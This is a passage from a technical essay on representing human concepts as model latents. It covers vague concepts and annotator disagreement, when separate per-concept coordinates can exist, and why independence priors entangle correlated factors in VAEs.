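Changing the rule does not solve this. Multiplying the degrees gives 0.25. Adding them and subtracting 1 (with a minimum of 0) gives the correct 0, but it also gives 0 for "large and large", which should get the same 0.5 as "large". No rule that uses only the two degrees can get both answers right, because "large" and "not large" have the same degree here.

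Votes don't have this problem if we count the people who accept the whole sentence. None of the three annotators would call the 62 cm object both large and not large. Edgington's theory of degrees works in a similar way. Her degrees behave like probabilities, so the degree of a combination depends on more than the degrees of its parts.

Another reply is to accept that the contradiction scores 0.5. Experiments by Alxatib and Pelletier and by Ripley suggest that people are about as willing to call a borderline case both tall and not tall as to call it neither. If so, a score of zero would not match how people talk. But fuzzy logic also gives too low a score to cautious statements such as "he is tall or of average height". People say this confidently of a man on the border between the two, yet the usual rule gives an "or" statement only the higher of its two parts' degrees of truth.

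In a model with one latent per concept, the scores for two concepts may not determine the score for their combination. Suppose half of a group of annotators call an object large and half call it heavy. The share who call it both could be anywhere from zero to half. A model that stores only the two scores of 0.5 cannot recover that share, even if both scores are accurate.

### Where people draw the line

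Labov (1973) asked people to name drawings of round vessels whose widths ranged from one to two and a half times their depth. People said "bowl" more often as the width increased, but there was no width at which they all switched from "cup". The boundary also shifted with the vessel's contents, as people were readier to say "bowl" if it held food (*Sémantique distributionnelle*, a Université Sorbonne Nouvelle course handout with Labov's figures).

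The same is true of categories with no obvious measurement behind them. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 students whether each of 540 items belonged to a category, such as whether an apple is a fruit, and asked them again a month later. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was. The 30 students agreed with one another and with their own earlier answers about highly typical members, such as chairs (furniture), and unrelated items, such as cucumbers. They disagreed with one another, and often with their own earlier answers, about items in between, such as bookends.

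One of the harder questions was whether a stroke is a disease. In the first session, 16 of the 30 students said yes, and by the second session 11 of the 30 had changed their answers. Nobody would have changed if each student had a fixed private boundary, and about 15 would have if each had answered at random with the same odds of a yes both times. So an individual annotator may not have a stable boundary either, at least for the hardest cases. Asking the same person twice is an easy way to check.

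Typicality ratings are an imperfect measure of degree of membership. Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, compared the two by reanalysing McCloskey and Glucksberg's data. The proportion of people who accepted an item as a member rose with its typicality, roughly as expected if people accept anything similar enough to an ideal example, or prototype. But there were systematic exceptions. Unfamiliar items got different typicality ratings from familiar ones that people were equally likely to accept. Looking like a member raised an item's typicality more than its membership, while having the right underlying nature had more effect on membership.

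An object can be more typical of one concept and still be judged a member of another. Hampton discusses an experiment in which Rips asked people to imagine a round object halfway in size between the largest American quarter and the smallest pizza. In one group, 63% judged it to be a pizza, but 69% of another group judged it more similar to a quarter. Hampton attributes this to the two concepts having different thresholds, since coins vary so little in size that an object must be very similar to a quarter to count as one.

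Osherson and Smith (1981) used typicality to argue that prototypes and fuzzy logic are incompatible. A guppy is not a typical pet or a typical fish, but it is an excellent example of a pet fish. Similarly, a striped apple is a better example of "striped apple" than of "apple". This is impossible under the minimum rule, because nothing can belong to "striped apple" to a higher degree than it belongs to "apple".

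Kamp and Partee (1995), in *Prototype theory and compositionality*, replied that most of Osherson and Smith's problems come from fuzzy logic and disappear under supervaluationism. The striped apple remains a problem, since every way of drawing the boundaries that counts something as a striped apple also counts it as an apple. They therefore distinguished concepts whose prototype determines what falls under them from concepts for which typicality and membership are independent. This seems right for apples. A striped apple is strange but still fully an apple, and the ratings that troubled Osherson and Smith measured strangeness. An ostrich should likewise get the full value on a latent for "bird". If annotators answer "how good an example of a bird is this?", the latent will learn typicality instead of membership.

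People can also disagree about which properties matter. In an earlier study, Hampton described to people an animal whose parents were both zebras but which, because of a special diet, looked and behaved exactly like a horse. Only a third agreed that it was really a zebra. Some people were going by ancestry and others by appearance, so no boundary on a single scale would describe their disagreement. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, makes a similar point about "intelligent", which leaves open which qualities count and how much weight each should have. A concept like this may need several latents before anyone can set a threshold.

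### Two sources of the same score

Égré treats the judgement that someone is tall as involving two uncertain quantities, the person's height and the threshold for "tall". If thresholds vary between people according to a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the share of people who would call an object of length $h$ large is

$$s(h) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

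where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is a smooth S-shaped curve. With a mean of 60 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, the 62 cm object scores 0.58. The three annotators' 0.67 was a rough estimate, as any share of three votes must be.

Annotators can also disagree because they don't know the object's length. An object 90 cm long is a clear case, but a photograph of it may be so blurred that it could show something only 30 cm long. If two annotators guess 90 cm and one guesses 30 cm, the object again scores 0.67. A sharper photograph would raise that score to 1, but it wouldn't change the score of the 62 cm object, whose length was already known.

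Variance separates the two cases. Let $p$ be the expected share of "large" votes, averaged over the lengths that the picture leaves open. Then

$$p(1-p) = \mathbb{E}[s(h)(1-s(h))] + \mathrm{Var}[s(h)].$$

The first term on the right is the disagreement that would remain if everyone knew the length. The second comes from not knowing the length. With the three annotators' thresholds, the total is about 0.22 for both objects. All of it is in the first term for the 62 cm object in a clear photograph, and all of it is in the second for the object in the blurred photograph, since every annotator would call a 90 cm object large and none would call a 30 cm object large.

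The votes alone measure only the total disagreement among annotators. To separate disagreement due to vagueness from disagreement due to missing information, one has to show annotators a better photograph, or tell them the length, and see whether they still disagree. Doing this for a sample of disputed pictures is probably the most useful single check for vagueness.

### Disagreement in widely used labels

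CIFAR-10 is a set of photographs, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as "cat", "dog" and "truck". For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson and colleagues (2019) built CIFAR-10H by collecting about 50 human judgements for each of the 10,000 test pictures. The votes are nearly unanimous for most pictures and spread over several classes for a few. Networks trained on these vote shares matched human uncertainty better than networks trained on single labels. They also did better than networks trained on one average distribution per class, so the votes must contain information about individual pictures. But very few animals are borderline cases between a cat and a dog. A split vote probably means that the picture is too small or unclear, so CIFAR-10H is a good source on missing evidence but a poor one on vagueness.

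The labels in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, involve more vague concepts. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two annotators label faces independently. The annotators agreed at least 95% of the time on only 12 of the 40 attributes, and their agreement on "high cheekbones", "pointed nose" and "oval face" was essentially random. Vagueness alone would not normally make agreement random, because people usually agree on the clear cases of a vague concept. The annotators may have had different ideas of what an oval face is, in which case there is no shared concept for a latent to learn.

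Raw agreement can also be too flattering. If two annotators each mark a rare attribute on a random 2% of pictures, they will agree 96% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The two random annotators have a kappa of 0.

Other disagreements in CelebA are labelling mistakes. Wu and colleagues found 5,068 repeated appearances of faces, and between 10 and 860 of them had contradictory labels, depending on the attribute. Their two annotators agreed on "no beard" more than 95% of the time, yet up to 40% of CelebA's negative labels for it were wrong. For "mouth slightly open", about 20% of the positive labels and 2% of the negative ones were wrong, and a model trained on corrected labels was more accurate than any reported before. *MAAD-Face* (2020) also checked CelebA's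 labels by hand and gave 85% as a rough indication of their overall accuracy. Designing a special latent for a vague concept would be wasted effort if the disagreement comes from careless labelling.

ImageNet has a similar mixture. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed by hand every remaining mistake that a few of the best models made on pictures with several permitted labels, where accuracy was already above 97%. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes were valid answers, and 40% were obvious errors. The title's question is a sorites problem, but some of the valid answers had been marked wrong only because they were missing from the permitted labels, so the share of valid answers is not an estimate of how much of ImageNet is vague.

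*Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence on uncertain labels for concept bottleneck models. In the study, 89 people each labelled two bird photographs for 28 groups of concepts, such as wing colour, which produced 4,984 sets of labels called CUB-S. For each group, people chose the options they found plausible and dragged bars to show how probable each was. Most people were reasonably well calibrated, but partly because they correctly gave zero to rare options such as purple. They tended to give too little probability to unlikely options and too much to likely ones, and their most common answers were 0 and 100.

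Collins and colleagues judged calibration against the average labels for the bird's species, though they stressed that these were not a definitive truth. That standard is sensible when the bird's back is hidden and the annotator has to guess its colour. It is less clear what good calibration means for a feather between orange and red. Collins and colleagues define a soft label as the probability that the concept is present, which assumes, as Williamson's account does, that there is a fact to be uncertain about.

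They also tested what happens when a person corrects a model's concepts but is unsure of the correction. Models trained only on labels with no uncertainty benefited much less from such corrections. Training on uncertain labels helped, but past some point more uncertainty was harmful. Models trained this way still struggled with CUB-S, where some people's uncertain answers turned a correct prediction into a wrong one.

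### Large for a bird

As with Rosch's piano, the right label for "large" depends on the comparison, so annotators who make different comparisons can seem to disagree about a borderline case. Two people with identical standards will label a 62 cm heron differently if one compares it with other birds and the other with everything in the collection. Specifying the comparison in the instructions removes this disagreement, but "large for a bird" still has borderline cases.

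The annotator can be part of the context too. Égré notes that a 16-year-old and a 50-year-old differ about who is old, and that people's own height partly influences whom they call tall. Clearer instructions are unlikely to remove these differences completely.

The comparison also affects which latents can vary separately. If "large" means large for its kind, turning a 62 cm bird into a 62 cm vehicle changes "large" from yes to no. Keeping the answer at yes would require a longer vehicle. If "large" means longer than 60 cm, the kind can change without affecting it. The second meaning is easier to give its own latent, but it is further from how people usually use the word.

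### Choosing a target

The simplest choice is a threshold, such as calling an object "large" if it is longer than 60 cm. Every object then has a correct label that anyone can check with a tape measure. Majority voting gives the same labels, since two of the three annotators say "large" exactly when the object is longer than 60 cm. These labels lose the gradation, because objects of 59 and 61 cm get opposite labels while objects of 61 and 200 cm get the same one. The latent also no longer represents quite the concept people have, because nobody's ordinary meaning of "large" includes that line. Égré points out that where a classifier should draw its line depends partly on how serious the different errors are, so a threshold that suits one use may be wrong for another.

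If a vague concept depends on something measurable, it is better to train the latent on the measurement itself and let each user apply a threshold afterwards. A latent for length in centimetres, for example, is not vague. This approach does not work for "oval face" or "intelligent" until someone decides what to measure.

Vote shares keep the gradation and don't require a decision about where the line is. They don't show why annotators disagreed, since a borderline object, a blurred photograph, an unclear comparison and a careless annotator can all produce a share of 0.67. They also require many votes. If the true share is 0.67, the standard error is about 0.27 with three annotators and 0.07 with fifty. Asking each person for a probability requires fewer people but takes more of their time, and it introduces the calibration errors that Collins and colleagues found. Verbal scales are quicker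 to use but ambiguous. The original annotators of the bird photographs could mark an answer "probably", and Collins and colleagues found that their choice of number for this word sometimes changed a model's accuracy dramatically. Any graded score also lets a model store information beyond the concept.

Another option is to train two latents, one for the degree to which the concept applies and one for how uncertain that degree is given the evidence. The 62 cm object would then have an intermediate degree and low uncertainty, and the blurred object would have high uncertainty. This gives up having exactly one latent per concept and requires labels that separate degree from uncertainty, such as votes on clear and blurred versions of the same picture. The uncertainty latents will probably also be correlated with one another, because blur makes size, colour and shape all harder to judge.

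Finally, a model can represent the annotators individually. It estimates the length $h$ once, and for annotator $j$ learns a threshold $t_j$ and a spread $w_j$, so that the probability of that person saying "large" is

$$P_j(\text{large}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(h-t_j)/w_j}}.$$

$w_j$ is small for a consistent annotator and larger for one who often changes their mind, as many of McCloskey and Glucksberg's students did. The model can compute a combination such as "large and heavy" for each annotator before averaging the answers, which preserves information that separate vote shares lose. This requires every annotator to label many pictures, and the data must record who gave which label, which the original bird annotations did not. Each annotator also ends up with their own version of "large", so someone still has to decide whose version the named latent should follow.

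## When a separate coordinate for each concept can exist

Once we know which concepts are correlated, nested or vague, it is useful to work out before training whether any model could meet all four demands: prediction, purity, separate control and independence. For some concept sets, no model could meet all four, even with unlimited data and a perfect training method.

### What each demand requires of the concepts

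Prediction and purity can both be achieved whenever the labelling rule is fixed, so that every picture $x$ has exactly one correct value $c_i(x)$ for each concept. The rule can be arbitrary, such as "large means longer than 60 cm". Setting $z_i(x) = c_i(x)$ then gives a latent that predicts the concept perfectly and carries nothing else. This works for any concept set, however correlated or nested, so "animal" and "bird" can each have an exact latent.

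The argument shows only that such latents exist. A network may be unable to compute the rule, and labels for some pictures don't determine the correct labels for the rest. The argument also requires a fixed rule. If two annotators label the same picture of a heron differently, no function of the picture can match them both, and a latent can at best predict what share of annotators will choose each label.

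Separate control has the stricter requirement that every combination of concept values be possible, because a person could reach any combination by changing one concept at a time. Conversely, if every combination is possible, a suitable decoder exists, because it could output a picture that shows the requested combination.

The *support* of the concepts is the set of value combinations that occur with non-zero probability. It is *factorised* if every combination of the concepts' individual values occurs, however rarely. Whether a decoder with separate control can exist depends on which pictures are possible, but whether it can be learned depends on the support of the training collection. For example, a picture of a flying dog is possible, but a collection without one gives the decoder no example to learn from.

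Independence is the strictest requirement, because latents that each predict one concept exactly can be independent only if the concepts are independent too. Independent concepts always have factorised support, since the probability of each combination of values is the product of the values' individual probabilities, which are all non-zero, but concepts with factorised support can still be dependent.

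In the 1,000-picture collection, "bird", "flies" and "large" occur in all eight combinations, so the three concepts can be controlled separately. But the combinations occur very unevenly, and the concepts can't be treated as independent. Only five pictures show something small that flies and isn't a bird, whereas independence would predict about 132.

The collection contains only three of the four combinations of "animal" and "bird", and no new picture could supply the fourth, a bird that is not an animal. One solution is to replace "animal", "bird" and "dog" with a single concept, "kind", whose four values are bird, dog, other animal and not an animal. All 16 combinations of kind, "flies" and "large" are then possible. Adding one picture of each of the six combinations missing from the collection would make its support factorised and hardly change the correlations. A decoder would probably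 need many more examples to draw those six combinations well.

| | Exact, pure latents | Separate control | Independent exact latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required of the concepts | a fixed labelling rule | every combination is possible | the concepts are independent |
| bird, flies, large | possible | possible | impossible |
| animal, bird | possible | impossible | impossible |
| kind, flies, large | possible | possible | impossible |

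The drawback is that "animal" no longer has its own setting. A person can change a bird into a dog or a lorry, and the correct value of "animal" follows from that choice.

### Four names for two quantities

Redundant names also occur among continuous quantities. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, describe an electrical circuit in which a current flows through a resistor. Instruments can measure the ambient temperature $T$, the resistance $R$, the current $I$ and the voltage $V$ separately, but two physical laws connect them:

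$$R = R_0\big(1 + \alpha(T - T_0)\big), \qquad V = IR.$$

Here $R_0$ is the resistance at a reference temperature $T_0$, and $\alpha$ describes how strongly resistance responds to temperature. Once the temperature and current are chosen, these laws determine the resistance and voltage, so the circuit has four named quantities but only two degrees of freedom.

Joshi and colleagues call the number of quantities that can vary freely the *effective dimensionality*. For $d$ factors that must satisfy $k$ smooth equations, none of which follows from the others, it is

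$$d_{\text{eff}} = d - k.$$

For the circuit it is $4 - 2 = 2$. Correlation alone does not reduce this number. A thermostat might correlate temperature and current, but each could still vary while the other stayed the same.

This count detects redundancy but can miss nesting. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, "every bird is an animal" becomes $\text{bird} \leq \text{animal}$. This inequality rules out one combination, a bird that is not an animal, without making either label computable from the other. A concept set with no redundant names may therefore still have impossible combinations.

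The data cannot show which two of the circuit's four quantities to keep. Five of the six possible pairs determine the other two quantities, as long as the current isn't zero. The exception is temperature and resistance, which give no information about the current. A model can reproduce all the measurements equally well by storing any of the five pairs. Joshi and colleagues point out that a learned feature for voltage is correct even though current and resistance already determine voltage. They conclude that the right level of description depends on the task and can't be determined from the representation.

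The choice of latents affects what it means to change one concept. Suppose the resistor is at its reference temperature, with a resistance of 10 ohms, a current of 2 amperes and a voltage of 20 volts. If the latents are temperature and current, doubling only the current raises the voltage to 40 volts. If they are voltage and current, doubling only the current leaves the voltage at 20 volts, so the resistance has to halve, which for a metal with $\alpha = 0.004$ per degree means cooling the resistor by 125 degrees. Changing only the current is therefore ambiguous unless we specify which other quantity stays the same.

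### Many ways to describe a ball's position

Even when the number of coordinates is fixed, there can be several reasonable ways to choose them. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, consider the position of a ball on a field. It can be described in Cartesian coordinates, as the distances $x$ and $y$ along and across the field, or in polar coordinates, as the distance $r$ and direction $\theta$ from a fixed point. A decoder could draw the ball from either pair.

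Simon and colleagues propose that a factor should affect the observation in its own way. If $f$ is the map from latents to observations, they require

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}^{\!\top} \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = 0 \quad \text{for } i \neq j,$$

which means that small changes in two different latents move the observation in perpendicular directions. This rules out many mixtures of factors but cannot decide between the two descriptions of the ball. Taking the ball's position as the observation, a change in $r$ moves it in the direction $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ and a change in $\theta$ moves it in the direction $(-\sin\theta, \cos\theta)$. Those directions are perpendicular, just as the directions for $x$ and $y$ are.

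If the ball were equally likely to be anywhere on a rectangular field, $x$ and $y$ would be independent but $r$ and $\theta$ would not, so requiring independence would select the Cartesian coordinates. Simon and colleagues instead use a weaker requirement, that all combinations of values can occur. Any $x$ can occur with any $y$ on a rectangular field, but some combinations of $r$ and $\theta$ are impossible, because the ball can be further from the centre in the direction of a corner than in the direction of a side. Their example of the requirement is altitude and temperature, which are correlated in nature but can still combine freely, because a room at high altitude can be heated.

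They prove that, under both requirements and one further condition, the latents are identifiable up to reordering and rescaling each one separately, without using labels or assuming that the latents are independent. The further condition excludes any structure that appears only when several latents vary together. It is needed because one could otherwise bend the grid lines slightly inside the rectangle while still having them cross at right angles and keeping every combination possible.

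This result is compatible with the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues because that theorem concerned arbitrary generative models, while Simon and colleagues consider only a restricted class. They trained 720 models on synthetic data that met their requirements. The models trained with a penalty for violating perpendicularity recovered the factors much better than those without it, and did about equally well whether or not the factors were independent.

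It is much less clear that human concepts meet these requirements. On a round field, distance from the centre and direction combine freely, except at the centre, where direction is undefined. But $x$ and $y$ do not, since a ball near the left edge cannot also be near the top. Requiring free combination would therefore favour polar coordinates here, but a spectator's idea of "left" doesn't change with the shape of the field. Labels that record which description people use can settle the choice.

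### Concepts as directions in a shared space

Several approaches drop the requirement that each concept has its own freely adjustable coordinate. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* models each picture as $x = f(z)$, where $z$ is a list of $d_z$ numbers and $f$ is differentiable and maps different lists to different pictures. Each concept is a linear map on this shared latent space, given by a matrix $A$, and a picture has the value $b$ for that concept if $Az = b$.

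A one-dimensional, or *atomic*, concept is a single vector $a$, and its value is $\langle a, z\rangle$, a weighted sum of the latents. For example, "red" might be one direction in the latent space and "size" another, and "small and dark red" would combine the two. The directions don't have to line up with individual latents or be perpendicular to each other. Correlated concepts are not a problem by themselves, because the theory does not restrict how they correlate in the original data.

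However, the atomic concepts must be linearly independent, meaning that none of their vectors is a weighted sum of the others. In the 1,000 pictures, every animal is either a bird or a dog, so

$$\text{animal} = \text{bird} + \text{dog}$$

for every picture. If the latents vary in every direction, the vector for "animal" must be the sum of the other two, which breaks the requirement. Someone could remove "animal" from the list and compute it afterwards. Adding pictures of cats would also break the equation, as long as "other animal" wasn't a concept on the list too.

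Nested concepts can still have linearly independent vectors. If only "bird" and "animal" are on the list, their vectors can point in different directions. Some latent point will then have the value 1 for "bird" and 0 for "animal", since linearly independent equations always have a solution. But no real picture is encoded at that point, so the decoder's output there may not make sense. Linear independence therefore makes it possible to read the two concepts separately, but does not ensure that they can be controlled separately.

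A theorem in *Learning Interpretable Concepts* shows that $n+2$ data sets are typically enough to find the directions of $n$ atomic concepts. The first is a general collection, for example of pictures, and the other $n+1$ are made by filtering it for particular concept values, such as dark red, with some Gaussian noise in the filtering. The filters must be varied enough, and for every two concepts there must be a data set filtered for the first but not the second. The result is unique up to the order, scale and zero point of the concepts.

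The number of data sets required depends on the number of concepts wanted, not on the size of the latent space. Five concepts in a 1,000-dimensional space would require about seven data sets, whereas most earlier results would require about 1,000. The experiments on synthetic data were much smaller, with two to four concepts in three to eight dimensions. The average correlation between recovered and true values was between 0.86 and 0.98. The theory assumes that the latents have a probability density. This suits graded concepts better than yes-or-no labels, because exact labels would confine the data to a few separate slices of the space.

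Sometimes the data determine only the space that a group of directions spans. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies how a language model works out a task from examples in its prompt. It describes each task as $w = U\beta$, where the columns of $U$ span a small subspace and $\beta$ gives the task's position within it. For any rotation $R$, replacing $U$ with $UR$ and $\beta$ with $R^\top\beta$ leaves $w$ unchanged, so the axes of the subspace are not identifiable, although the subspace itself is under the paper's assumptions.

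Tang and colleagues tested this idea in Llama-3-8B, a language model whose activations at each layer have 4,096 dimensions. They corrupted the examples in a prompt, then replaced part of the model's activations with those from the clean prompt. Copying a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while copying everything outside it restored none. This is good evidence that the subspace carries information about the task, but its coordinates have no names, and a person would still need labels to pick out meaningful directions within it.

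### Matching blocks instead of single latents

A set of latents can also represent a set of concepts jointly. Marconato and colleagues define *block-wise alignment*, in which the concepts and the latents are divided into non-overlapping blocks. Each block of latents may depend on only one block of concepts. The latents within a block may mix those concepts in any way, as long as the concepts' values can be recovered from the latents' average values and a person can anticipate how the latents will respond to a change in the concepts.

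A block of several latents suits the concept "kind". A single latent with the values 1 for bird, 2 for dog, 3 for other animal and 4 for not an animal would order the kinds arbitrarily, with "dog" between "bird" and "other animal". A one-hot code, the usual alternative, uses four latents and sets exactly one of them to 1. These latents can't vary independently of each other, but together they form one block that can combine with any value of "flies" or "large". Polar coordinates for a ball's position are also an acceptable block, since they depend on both $x$ and $y$ but on nothing else.

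Blocks can also have causal links between them. For example, a user knows that heating a piece of metal can change its colour. Marconato and colleagues describe a model with one latent for the temperature in Celsius, another for the temperature in Fahrenheit and a third for colour. Heating the metal should change all three, but changing only the colour should leave both temperature latents unchanged. Their definition therefore allows correlated concepts to be represented separately.

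The formal definition doesn't limit how many concepts a block can contain, so one block could contain all of them. Marconato and colleagues rely on the second condition to prevent this, because people would struggle to understand a block that mixed "nose shape" with "sky colour". They suggest user studies to measure how well people understand a block, and acknowledge that the results depend on what each person knows. A claim of block-wise alignment therefore gives little information unless it comes with a list of the blocks.

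### Concepts that need more than one dimension

Some concepts are hard to represent well with one number, even when nothing else is in the block. Numbering the days of the week from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday puts those two days at opposite ends of a line, although Monday follows Sunday. A circle avoids the problem. Day $k$ becomes the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right),$$

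and adding a number of days becomes a rotation. Neither coordinate is a concept by itself. The first has the same value for Tuesday as for Sunday, for example, so a person needs both coordinates to read the day.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reported circular representations of days and months in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It also found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B used such circles to answer questions that required adding days or months. This was early evidence that searching for one direction per concept could miss how a model represents something.

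*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) questions the exact shape. One of its tests gives Llama-3.1-8B 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five levels of confidence, and records where the model's activation falls relative to a fitted ring. The test is informative because a model that represented hesitation between Monday and Wednesday by moving along the ring would pass through Tuesday at the halfway point. With a separate spoke for each day, it could represent doubt without passing through Tuesday. With either shape, "day of the week" takes up more than one dimension.

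### When two models' concepts can be translated

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may use different latents to do it. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's without knowing which latent he uses. Such a guarantee would be relevant to ARC's worry that an AI's internal variables might not match any concept a person would recognise.

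Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, are independent given each agent's latent, a condition they call *mediation*. They show that Alice has the guarantee exactly when her latent also satisfies *redundancy*, meaning that $X_1$ alone determines it and so does $X_2$ alone. A latent with both properties is a *natural latent*.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas. Any reasonably large chunk of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature accurately, so redundancy holds. Given the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk provides almost no information about the state of a distant one, so mediation holds.

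The guarantee holds because Bob's latent accounts for everything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common. If each part determines Alice's latent, then her latent is something they have in common, so Bob's latent must determine it. The guarantee also requires this redundancy. Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent, since knowing $X_1$ leaves nothing about it uncertain. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must then be a function of $X_1$, and by the same reasoning it must be a function of $X_2$.

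The conditions can also hold approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with unknown bias. Knowing the second batch leaves, on average, only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether the first had more heads or tails. Their theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

Natural latents do not always exist, and everyday concepts often fail the mediation condition. For example, the front and back halves of a picture of a dog may each be enough to show that the animal is a dog, so "dog" satisfies the redundancy condition. But the halves also share the dog's breed, its colour and the lighting, so knowing that it is a dog does not make them independent. A natural latent for the two halves, if there is one, would have to include these shared features too.

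The first half of the argument still applies, since it used only the redundancy of Alice's latent. Any latent that fully explains what the two halves share must determine whether the picture shows a dog. This is encouraging for reading concepts from a model, but it doesn't establish how complicated the translation is or provide a separate coordinate for "dog". The result is also less useful for vague concepts, because redundancy fails too if the front half of a medium-sized dog suggests "large" and the back half doesn't.

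### Would a well-chosen list avoid the problem?

A designer could leave out every concept name that follows from the rest. Kind, "flies" and "large" could then replace separate latents for "animal", "bird" and "dog", and temperature and current could be kept without voltage. This works well for separate control, because such a list can have factorised support. The omitted names can still have exact readings, because a short formula computes "animal" from kind or voltage from current and temperature.

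Users cannot directly set the concepts that the list omits. An engineer who wants to set the voltage has to work out which current to choose, and someone else has already decided that the temperature will stay constant as the voltage changes. Different people also need different lists. A birdwatcher might want "eagle" and "sparrow" where another user only wants "bird", and the data don't determine which list is right.

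Choosing the list also requires knowing all the links between concepts in advance, including those that involve many concepts at once, like the rule that connects the rows and columns of a Sudoku board. Adding a concept later can undo this work. For example, "wing colour" has no value for dogs, so it cannot combine freely with kind. One response is to use latents that are active only when their parent concept applies.

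A list of concepts with no redundancy can still contain strong correlations. In *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025) assume that each human concept corresponds to one or more of the causal variables behind the data. A separate method first learns those variables without labels, and their method then uses a small number of labels to match the variables to concepts. Their guarantee for a limited number of labels holds only if the learned variables are not too correlated. In the simplest case, where each concept is a rescaled variable plus noise, every correlation between variables must be below $1/14$, about 0.07.

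None of the label pairs in the 1,000 pictures would meet that standard, since even "dog" and "large" have a correlation of 0.13. Meeting the limit is enough for the guarantee, but the method may work without it. Fokkema and colleagues report good results with few labels even when the learned variables were not fully disentangled. But a designer who has removed every redundant name must still handle strongly correlated pairs such as "bird" and "flies". Neither name is redundant, and someone may well want to change one without the other.

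## Training without concept labels when factors are correlated

"Bird" and "flies" are strongly correlated, but someone may well want a separate latent for each. The most direct way to train them is to label every picture for both concepts. This is expensive, so researchers have looked for methods that don't require concept labels. The early methods trained latents to be independent, which makes correlated factors harder to separate. Newer methods replace independence with weaker requirements. "Bird" and "flies" can meet most of these requirements, but "animal" and "bird" cannot.

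### Why an independent prior favours entangled latents

Suppose foot length $c_1$ and body height $c_2$ are both Gaussian with variance 1 (after rescaling) and have a correlation of 0.8. Their sum has variance $1 + 1 + 2(0.8) = 3.6$, their difference has variance $0.4$, and the covariance of the sum and the difference is zero. The latents

$$u_1 = \frac{c_1 + c_2}{\sqrt{3.6}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{c_1 - c_2}{\sqrt{0.4}}$$

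are therefore independent standard Gaussians, exactly as a VAE's usual prior requires. A model with these latents can draw them from the prior, convert them back to foot length and height, and generate people in the right proportions. If the model used $c_1$ and $c_2$ as its latents instead, it would draw them independently and generate too many tall people with small feet.

Träuble and colleagues prove that this problem is general. In outline, the argument is:

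1. The prior makes the latents independent. If the latents are disentangled, each one is an invertible function of a single factor.
2. Functions of independent variables are also independent. The factors in the pictures that the model generates are therefore independent, so $p_\theta(c) = \prod_i p_\theta(c_i)$.
3. The factors in the real data are dependent, so their distribution $p^*(c)$ differs from $p_\theta(c)$.
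4. If the model draws each combination of factors correctly, and each picture determines its factors, then $D_{KL}(p^*(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)) = D_{KL}(p^*(c)\,\|\,p_\theta(c)) > 0$. The disentangled model therefore fails to match the distribution of the data.
5. The proposition assumes that some smooth invertible map turns the true distribution of the factors into the prior. A model that uses this map to define its latents matches the data perfectly, and by steps 1 to 4 those latents must be entangled.

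The mismatch depends on how strongly the factors are correlated. Among all models with independent factors, the smallest possible divergence from the data is the mutual information between the true factors. For two Gaussians with correlation $r$, this is $-\tfrac12\log_2(1-r^2)$, which is 0.74 bits per picture at a correlation of 0.8 but only 0.03 bits at 0.2. Mixing the factors therefore does little to improve a model's fit when the correlation is weak.

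Like the sum and difference, the latents $z_1 = c_1$ and $z_2 = (c_2 - 0.8c_1)/0.6$ are independent. Here $z_1$ measures foot length exactly. But height is $c_2 = 0.8z_1 + 0.6z_2$, so increasing $z_1$ alone makes the decoder draw a taller person with longer feet. A latent can therefore satisfy prediction and purity but fail separate control.

Träuble and colleagues give three reasons why it matters if the latents mix two factors that nearly always go together. The correlation may be different in later data, for instance if the training pictures showed only people of one sex and age group. A user may want to generate an unusual combination of the factors. And in decisions about people, one factor may be a protected attribute that should not influence the prediction of the other.

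Letting the model learn a dependent prior would remove the penalty for correct latents, but also a constraint on wrong ones. Simon and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the decoder copies its latents into the observation and a flexible prior reproduces the distribution of the data. This model fits perfectly without separating any factors, so if the independence assumption is dropped, another constraint has to replace it.

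### How much the factors mix in practice

The proposition concerns models that fit the data perfectly, whereas a real VAE optimises only a bound on the likelihood, and its architecture may favour separate latents. To see what happens in practice, Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models, 2,880 of them without supervision. For each data set and strength of correlation, they trained 180 unsupervised models, using six VAE methods with six settings each and five random seeds per setting.

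The data sets were Shapes3D, dSprites (white shapes on a black background) and MPI3D (pictures of a robot arm). In each one, the experimenters made two factors correlated by sampling pictures with a probability proportional to

$$e^{-d^2/(2\sigma^2)},$$

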